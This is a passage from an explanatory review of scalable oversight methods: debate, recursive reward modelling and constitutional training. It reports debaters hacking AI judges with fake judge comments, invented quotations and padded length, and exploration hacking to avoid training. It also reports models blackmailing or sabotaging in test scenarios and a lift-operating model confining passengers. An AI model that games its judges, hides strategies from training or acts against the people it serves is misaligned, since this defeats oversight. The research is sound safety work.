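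Whether helpers can keep up depends on how much each side gains from greater capability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, on which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. In a chain of *n* steps, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. All the steps have to succeed, so the chance of overall success is

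$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

where *G*ⱼ and *H*ⱼ are the ratings of the overseer and its opponent at step *j*.

Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and that the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents. Overseeing the final model in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 58% of the time, but four steps succeed only 52% of the time, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If the game gives overseers no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two succeed only 6% of the time. A longer chain is therefore useful only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, which is a version of the assumption that judging is easier than doing.

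Engels and colleagues fitted ratings to real models in four games and estimated the best achievable success rate at a 400-point gap in general capability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
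| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely better than guessing, which would succeed half the time. Christiano's hope has some support, however, because overseers gained more than their opponents from greater capability in every game except backdoor code. Even in that game, more capable models mainly wrote backdoors that worked more often, and the ones that worked were no harder to detect.

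The estimates are too rough to predict whether a real chain would succeed. Engels and colleagues told models to act as opponents instead of training them to, and the formula treats the steps as independent. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink, which is the same uncertainty as the unknown value of *k*.

### What better judging leaves untouched

Replacing the assisted contractor with a flawless judge, who would need no helpers, would remove inherited errors, incomplete splits and shared blind spots. All three are forms of fallible evaluation that arise from the way recursive reward modelling tries to improve the evaluator.

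Recursive reward modelling gives people helpers for evaluating a policy, but leaves the rest of the training loop the same. On long tasks, the policy can still gain from early steps that make later ones score well. Even correct rewards don't establish what its motives are. Helpers that interpret its internals might narrow down the possibilities, but people would need a way to check those helpers too. Leike and colleagues also set aside the question of whose preferences a model should follow.

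Researchers do not yet know how much the method improves the evaluator in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank recursive reward modelling, debate and step-by-step reward models for agents in real use. McAleese and colleagues described the most direct test, in which one policy is trained on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, and the results are compared. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

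## Objections to debate

In debate, a second model argues against the first in front of a judge. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The main theoretical objection is that a capable dishonest model can build an argument that an honest opponent cannot refute, even when the opponent can identify the conclusion as false.

### What the comparison with PSPACE establishes

Call the debaters Alice and Bob, and suppose the judge is a fast algorithm *H* that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the shortest debate about a question *q*, Alice makes a statement *x* and Bob replies with *y*. Alice can win exactly when

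$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

which means that some statement *x* leads the judge to "yes" whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". Irving and colleagues obtained their PSPACE result by letting the number of turns grow polynomially with the size of the question. For each problem in the class, there is then a fast judge under whom perfect play produces the right answer.

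In one example, Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a limit with 400 binary digits, this takes about 400 rounds.

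The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what training can reward if the debaters play perfectly, but not that real debaters can play that well. To pick the right half, Bob has to know which count is wrong, and the best known way of counting the primes would take him around 2²⁰⁰ steps, a number with 61 digits.

The theorem also assumes a judge who never misapplies the rules, but people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. It doesn't cover simulations that involve chance either. Alice could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no single step to challenge.

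### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments from 2020 in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters could exploit several weaknesses in the rules, and the researchers fixed many of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

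They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a debater claims that the chemical plant can safely run at a higher pressure and supports this with 100 plausible steps about loads, materials and valves. One step is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The opponent knows from long experience with similar plants that the conclusion is false, but cannot turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

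1. The opponent has to point to a faulty step, and can only guess.
2. The judge checks that step and finds the flaw 1% of the time. In the other 99%, the step is sound and the liar appears to be right.
3. The opponent could say instead that there must be a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument with 100 steps, so the judge can't reward the remark.
4. The judge could check more steps, but would have to check 50 of them for an even chance of finding the flaw.

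Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, using a new statement, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and still only one is false.

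Ordinary arguments are less tidy than this, but Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. A commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but replied that an expert may suspect an argument because of intuition gained from solving many similar problems, which is hard to defend before a judge.

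Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which a fast randomised check of a reasonably short written proof can verify. That limit removes most of the advantage that PSPACE seemed to offer. They made an exception for arguments that still hold when a few steps are wrong. If a conclusion fails only when at least 20 of its 100 steps are wrong, checking ten at random will expose a bad argument about 90% of the time.

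### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a debate that honest players with limited computing power can win. In one version, Alice writes out her entire reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

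The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction. This works only if small errors in such predictions do not add up to a different conclusion. If an error of at most δ in each probability shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *K*δ, the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this result in the proof language Lean.

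The plant argument would no longer defeat the honest side, because the protocol requires steps that a person could judge and assumes that the debaters can predict those judgements. Bob could check all 100 steps and find the bad one, but Alice has to write them all out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI may become far too long when broken into steps that people can judge. If the length grew as the cube of the original, 1,000 steps would become a billion. Debaters could avoid this by expanding only the disputed parts, but that would make obfuscation possible again.

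### Making the liar find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, which keeps the shortcut but changes who has to locate the mistake. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

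In the plant argument, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being right. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she nearly always picks a sound step, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing.

Bob could also express the same vague doubt about a sound argument, so an honest Alice needs an argument that such doubts cannot overturn. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In simplified notation, the argument has stability *s* if

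$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\;\le\; s\,\varepsilon$$

however the errors in different subclaims coincide. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, *s* is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step is compatible with certainty that one of them is wrong. Suppose instead that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which takes an average doubt of 25%, so *s* is only 4.

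The protocol has two guarantees. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is obfuscated. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol errs by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. This is a problem for mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for those parts of an argument.

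The July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem, which was wrong in an earlier version because of how it defined stability. The corrected theorem does not yet provide a training method. Its bound on Bob's effort is multiplied by 8 for every subclaim in a round, which comes to a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy with a procedure that requires the truth in advance, so ordinary training might not find it.

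Learning also slows as debates get deeper. With *d* rounds, developers need roughly *s*ᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. For *s* = 4 and six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates, compared with a million if Bob picks at random among ten subclaims in each round. The protocol is a substantial improvement for stable arguments, but nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter are stable.

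*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for problems in a close relative of PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The judge therefore has little work to do, but this does not help a debater who can't find the flaw. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient proofs by a single model with no opponent, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol meant to be optimal for each problem.

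### Judges who lack information

Many debate experiments hide information from the judge, including the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. In that experiment, the lying debater had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. When the liar could change its claim, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was 74.4% instead of 88.9%, which means much of the benefit came from holding the liar to one claim.

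Later experiments used questions about long passages that only the debaters could read. Short debates between people did not significantly help the judges in 2022, but longer debates between strong human debaters did in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains with AI debaters in 2024. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters through self-play on such questions, which made judges more accurate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can see the passage, so some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than evaluating it better.

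These experiments are much more informative about a contractor who never reaches page 31, and so needs help finding evidence, than about one who reads the page and doesn't understand it.

### Judges who lack skill

Debate has a smaller advantage over a single adviser when the judge can see everything but is less capable than the debaters. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found this in 2024 on mathematics, coding and logic tasks.

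Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting every solution.

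| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In both pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. In the other three, the critic was better at this and the judge checked its objections. Debate mainly stopped those judges from accepting wrong solutions, the error that reinforces bad behaviour in the policy being trained. Five pairings are too few to tell whether these conditions or general capability explain the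 benefit, since the three that benefited were also the most capable.

In this experiment, rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique accounted for most of the benefit. The theoretical case for debate depends on long exchanges that narrow a dispute step by step, so the result is much stronger evidence for giving the judge a critic than for the theory.

People may also respond to debate differently than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. If that difference is real, experiments with weak AI judges could understate how much debate helps people.

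### Training the debaters

None of these tests on skill trained the debaters to win, and it is during such training that a policy has a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to win as both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed throughout, gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, the same judge assessed Alice's solutions without Bob's criticism.

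Without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before and Alice's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

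The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability is more valuable, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The result also shows that an opponent can reduce the problem of optimising an imperfect score, which all outcome-based training shares, without a better judge.

But Bob learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

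When the judge was deliberately weakened, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the standard judge's level, although she used capital letters and accusations of her own. So an extra turn can help a weak judge even when neither side argues as the designers hoped.

Kenton and colleagues ran another experiment that bears directly on whether lies are easier to refute than to tell. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions well when they gave him the true answers as a training signal, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Recognising a wrong solution was evidently much easier than convincing this judge that it was wrong.

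In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues that year, accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in emphasis partly to easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve. Both experiments used mathematics, where a definite answer exists. Persuasive nonsense might succeed more often in debates about research plans or value judgements.

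### Which objections are specific to debate

Obfuscation is a problem for other methods as well as debate. Barnes pointed out an equivalent problem in amplification, in which a model answers a question by splitting it into smaller ones. A split may include questions that the model can't answer, and nobody can tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of questions. Recursive reward modelling has the same problem if it divides an evaluation into parts that the helpers can't judge. An unaided rater who read all 100 steps about the plant could also miss the flaw.

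A flawless judge would solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it would know that the conclusion was false. Approving steps in advance would not solve it, because each step looks sound to a fallible judge. A tool that reads the debaters' internals might detect that both models represent the conclusion as false, even though it could not locate a flaw that neither has found. Obfuscation is therefore a failure of fallible evaluation, and it is most damaging to methods that rely on splitting arguments up.

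Another common objection is that training a model to convince people amounts to training it to deceive them. Irving and colleagues admit that this sounds dangerous, but point out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents already learn to exploit flaws in their reward functions. A single model can also mislead human raters, while debate at least rewards an opposing model for exposing the deception.

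Objections about the contest itself are specific to debate. One side may have the easier job, as Bob did before the word limit, and then winning is weak evidence of being right. Irving and colleagues also worried that training could go in cycles. Two honest debaters might forget how to refute lies because they never meet any, and lying would then start to win again. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of such cycles, but they trained only one kind of debate on one kind of problem.

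### Whether the verdict is a consequence

A debate with several turns is consequence-based in the narrow sense, because training also rewards each debater's earlier turns based on the verdict. This makes multi-step reward hacking possible. Bob's critique is an exception if it is the last thing the judge reads.

Prover-estimator debate is not myopic, even though it gives rewards in every round. Alice maximises the sum of her rewards, and the later ones are larger so that an honest player can recover early losses. Irving and colleagues considered a version of debate with a different pair of agents at each turn, so that no agent would have a reason to defend an earlier agent's lie. The judge would then have to assess statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than deciding who won.

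Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as a kind of process-based feedback, because the judge checks whether a chain of reasoning is one that people would endorse. But it is also outcome-based, because a verdict on the quality of the reasoning can still reward earlier turns for what happens in later ones.

If two models debate whether an agent should take a proposed action, and the judge decides before the agent acts, the verdict is foresight approval of that action. A developer could therefore use debate to produce the approval that MONA requires, although the debaters would still be trained on the outcome of their debate.

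### What a safety case needs beyond the game

Even a perfect debate protocol would be only part of an argument that an AI system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out the rest for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The agent works in a sealed data centre and sends back a report after, for example, 12 hours. The developer has to defend four claims:

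1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors does not grow during deployment.
4. The errors that remain cannot add up to serious harm.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. Besides good rules, even that claim requires that human judgements not be systematically wrong and that true answers have arguments debaters can lay out step by step. The last condition may not hold for research taste that people acquire through long experience.

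The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some high-scoring strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The sketch proposes several ways to detect this but says that nobody knows how to rule it out reliably, which it calls a major gap.

For the third claim, the developer keeps debating and retraining on the agent's work during deployment. For the fourth, the sketch pessimistically assumes that every error is the most harmful one available. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. That is tolerable if sabotage requires 50 bad actions, but not if it requires five.

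The same reasoning modifies Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings. With a residual error rate ε, the total loss over *T* decisions can grow as

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon\,T$$

where ρ is again the most that one decision can cost and *k* the delay before retraining. If ρ and *k* are 1 and ε is 1%, the limit after a million decisions rises from 1,000 to 11,000, ignoring constant factors. The average loss per decision no longer shrinks towards zero, because imperfect judging leaves a steady rate of mistakes.

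A flawless judge would remove the worry about human errors, but not exploration hacking or the need for low stakes. Both would also remain if the developer replaced debate with human feedback, recursive reward modelling or a constitution. The sketch does not claim that a developer could make a strong case of this kind with 2025 techniques, and it does not cover deployments where one mistake could be catastrophic.

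## Objections to constitutional methods

Constitutional methods give the judge, usually an AI model, a written principle instead of the opponent's criticisms it would hear in a debate. The objections specific to these methods concern the wording of the principles and how a model interprets them.

### Imitation first, then reward

In the writing stage of the 2022 method, a model answered about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then criticised and rewrote each answer four times. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a language model wrote the rest. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the underlying model to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers. Each training example contained only the original prompt and an answer, so the new model was not trained on the principles or the critiques.

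The scoring stage is reinforcement learning with a feedback model instead of human raters. The model compares each pair of answers using a principle drawn at random from a separate list of 16.

Objections to outcome-based reward apply fully only to the scoring stage. In the writing stage, the model gets no reward for errors the critic misses. If a critique misses the failed valves in a summary of the chemical plant report, the new model imitates one bad summary, but training does not search for other omissions that the critic would miss, as reinforcement learning does in the scoring stage. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

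The writing stage passes on the mistakes of the model that does the writing. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first. A critique may therefore have had little effect on the revision it seems to explain.

### Principles that rank answers in opposite orders

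Sensible principles can conflict with each other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a health question, "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". The principle "be helpful" favours the first, and "refer to experts" favours the second.

Something similar happened in one of Bai and colleagues' examples, where a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. In its third critique, the model recommended saying that theft is illegal, but in its fourth, apparently under a principle about suitability for young children, it recommended leaving that out. The new model was trained on the revisions from every round, so a conflict like this on a training prompt would teach it both versions.

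In the scoring stage, the outcome can depend on how many principles favour each side. Suppose 12 of the 16 principles concern danger, and under each of them the feedback model gives an 80% chance that a summary with a prominent warning is better. The other four discourage alarmism, and under each of those it gives 20%. The reward model's input doesn't include the principle behind each judgement, so it learns the average, 65%. Human raters who split 65 to 35 would produce the same signal, and training would exaggerate the majority's preference in the same way.

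If the developer deletes eight of the danger principles as near-duplicates, four remain on each side, the average falls to 50%, and the preference disappears. Repeating similar principles can therefore set priorities that nobody chose. Bai and colleagues say that many of their writing-stage principles were quite similar.

Longer documents also contain conflicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published specification of how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and collected answers from 12 models. Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the specification. By majority vote, the judges found a problem with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where those models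 disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least.

Some of these requests seem to have no fully compliant answer. Under the specification, models should assume good intentions but also avoid harm, and some information has both dangerous uses and legitimate research uses. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so their percentages do not measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

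### One rule, several readings

A judge can also misread a rule that doesn't conflict with any other rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put preventing harm to humans above obeying them. The model had received news that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety. The laws already set the order of priority, so the problem was how the model understood "harm".

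He and colleagues also adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half the conversations. For two of those rules, including one about desiring only humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85%.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement in constitutional training, because He and colleagues changed the form of the principles. The original principles ask which of two replies better supports, for example, freedom and equality. The rewritten ones require a single reply to support them, which is hard to judge when the reply is a soup recipe.

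Zhang and colleagues gave all their judge models the full Model Spec, yet any two agreed on only 68–77% of answers. Judges flagging answers at random, at the same average rate, would have agreed on about 52%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude Sonnet 4 found that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual.

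Human raters also interpret their written instructions differently. In the projects that Casper and colleagues surveyed, raters' agreement ranged from 63% to 77%, close to the range for these AI judges. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but using AI judges has not eliminated the problem of interpretation.

### Where people and AI judges differ

Buyl and colleagues compared human and AI judgements on two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had chosen between pairs of replies. They had GPT-4o decide which reply, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In others, every principle that favoured a reply favoured the same one, and they counted how often each judge chose the reply that no principle favoured.

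They also used the conflicts to infer how each judge ranked the principles. The last column of the table gives the share of principle pairs that each judge ranked in the opposite order from the human raters. This share would be about 50% if the two rankings were unrelated.

| Judge | Chose against agreeing principles (Anthropic data) | Same measure (PKU data) | Priorities reversed from people's (Anthropic data) |
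|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – |
| Reward model trained on the raters' choices (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% |

Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice arbitrary when it goes against principles that agree with each other. That word seems too strong, because the raters had not worked from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misread some of them. The figures are better evidence of a difference between human and GPT-4o judgments than of poor human judgment.

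GPT-4o's own record was near-perfect because it was agreeing with its own reading of the principles. A developer who tests a policy with the same judge that trained it could get similarly flattering results.

The rankings suggest that replacing people with an off-the-shelf AI judge changes which principles take priority, though the differences depended on the dataset. On the PKU data, DeepSeek-V3 reversed only 16.1% of the human raters' priorities.

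### Biases of a single judge

Wang and colleagues point out that training on AI feedback passes the judge's blind spots and linguistic habits on to the policy, which can learn to cater to them. In the experiments described earlier, AI judges favoured long critiques, were misled by invented comments and gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

In constitutional training, the judge can very closely resemble the policy it evaluates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that AI feedback has worked even when both were fine-tuned from the same starting model. But if both inherited an error from that model, the judge will rate it as correct.

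A feedback model's odd preference can affect all 183,000 comparisons, whereas one person's has a limited effect among 40 human raters. Drawing a different principle for each comparison does not solve this, because the same model still judges every comparison. The difference is one of degree, since people also share biases, such as a liking for long answers. A flawless judge would remove the problem, so it is a form of fallible evaluation.

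Bai and colleagues also found that when their feedback model reasoned before judging, it was nearly certain of its choice, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. They therefore limited its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A label of 99% trains the reward model to score two answers about 4.6 points apart, whereas a label of 60% trains it to score them 0.4 points apart. The limit made training more robust, but it also means that a slightly better answer and a far better one often get the same label.

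### What an AI judge removes

An AI judge almost entirely removes some of the problems with human judges. It doesn't get tired, it doesn't rush as people paid per item might, and it can read all of a 40-page safety report. It also spares people much of the unpleasant work of provoking and reading harmful answers. Each comparison costs so much less that a developer can relabel a whole dataset after changing a principle.

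Using a model to judge outputs against written principles makes judgements more consistent only up to a point. A single model brings the same habits to every comparison, but it can still interpret "harm" in a vague rule narrowly in one case and broadly in another. The choice between conflicting values moves from the raters to the people who write the principles and the model that interprets them. The method also has the bootstrapping problem, because the model must already be trustworthy to serve as the judge.

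The best-known evidence for AI judges is weaker than it looks. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged constitution-trained models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. But the people who provided those labels had been asked simply to choose the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies like "I can't answer that". In the new tests, crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better instructions, which the original human labelers could have followed too.

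Bai and colleagues also warn that if developers need less human feedback, they may deploy models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

### Who writes the principles

Researchers at Anthropic chose the original principles for an experiment and recommended that a wider group refine later ones. In one attempt at this, described by He and colleagues, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect more than 1,100 statements and over 38,000 votes from about 1,000 US adults. The organisers kept statements with enough support within the opinion groups they had identified, then reworded them for training.

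The participants disagreed. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that its training should exclude the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A third was that an AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The developers had to filter the proposals, which gave much of the discretion back to them. He et al. argue that this kind of process lacks the safeguards of lawmaking, such as elections, judicial review and a public record of what the drafters meant.

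Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, is mainly the company's own work. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers and list several Claude models as co-authors in *Claude's Constitution*. The models' involvement may help later models read the text as intended, but it also gives existing models some influence over their successors' values.

None of the replacements in the substitution test settles who should decide. With human feedback, whoever hires and instructs the raters makes the same decision, and outsiders usually have less to read about it.

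### Teaching the rules to the policy

In the 2022 method, the policy learns from the effects of the principles, not from their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a different approach, which teaches the policy the text of its safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used this approach for its o-series reasoning models.

Deliberative alignment also combines imitation and reward. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), developers give a reasoning model the specifications for each safety category and collect the reasoning it writes. They train on those examples, then use reinforcement learning. BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment* explains that a judge model scores responses against the specification during reinforcement learning. A developer could get some of the benefit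 by putting the policies in every prompt, but that would make the prompts very long.

The policy can now apply a rule to a request that no training example resembles. But judge bias and ambiguity remain, and the policy also has to interpret the text. If it misreads the text in the same way as the judge, the score will not reveal the mistake. Knowing the rules can also help a model argue its way around them. Khursheed and colleagues' constitution-trained models did this when they were rewarded for harmful answers.

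The base model still affects how safely the trained model behaves. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied weaker models that learned this kind of reasoning from stronger ones, and attributed their unsafe behaviour to the base model.

### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

Anthropic has tested whether explanations generalise better than examples of good behaviour alone. Kutasov and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different kinds of transcript.

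| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| It also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| It advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. These data resembled the tests much less than the other datasets did, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data about dilemmas similar to those in the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

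These results support teaching reasons but do not isolate the effect of the reasons. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Misbehaviour was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

The comparison is also between two kinds of imitation. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning when the rewards were well aligned, but they do not report a direct comparison of explanations with rewards. It is therefore still unknown whether explanations generalise better than rewarding behaviour alone, although they clearly did better than imitating behaviour alone.

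Another experiment trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the tests. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these benefits would persist if the tasks rewarded hacking. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the models had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

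Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that the text can matter. They trained models on synthetic documents about a specification before the usual fine-tuning, a step they call model spec midtraining. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. A developer can use this step to influence motives that the later training leaves open, but a bad specification could also do harm that would not be visible in the fine-tuning examples.

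### Inspecting and revising a constitution

Defenders of constitutional methods point out that every training method embodies some principles, even if nobody writes them down. Training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels or more, which developers often keep private. Bai and colleagues argue that even if a developer published the labels, nobody could work out their combined effect. By contrast, anyone can read the 16 principles in their constitution in a few minutes and object to one of them.

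Written principles are also easier to change. When Bai and colleagues' models became too harsh, they rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers. The behaviour seemed to improve, and they needed no new human labels. Zhang and colleagues' method can help find the passages that need attention, because when models disagree, the text often has a gap or contradiction.

A readable text is a good guide to a model's behaviour only if its details affect the result of training, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Li and colleagues' models responded to the specification. But in Bai and colleagues' writing stage, using more principles did not make the revisions noticeably more or less harmless, perhaps because the model relied mostly on its general idea of harm.

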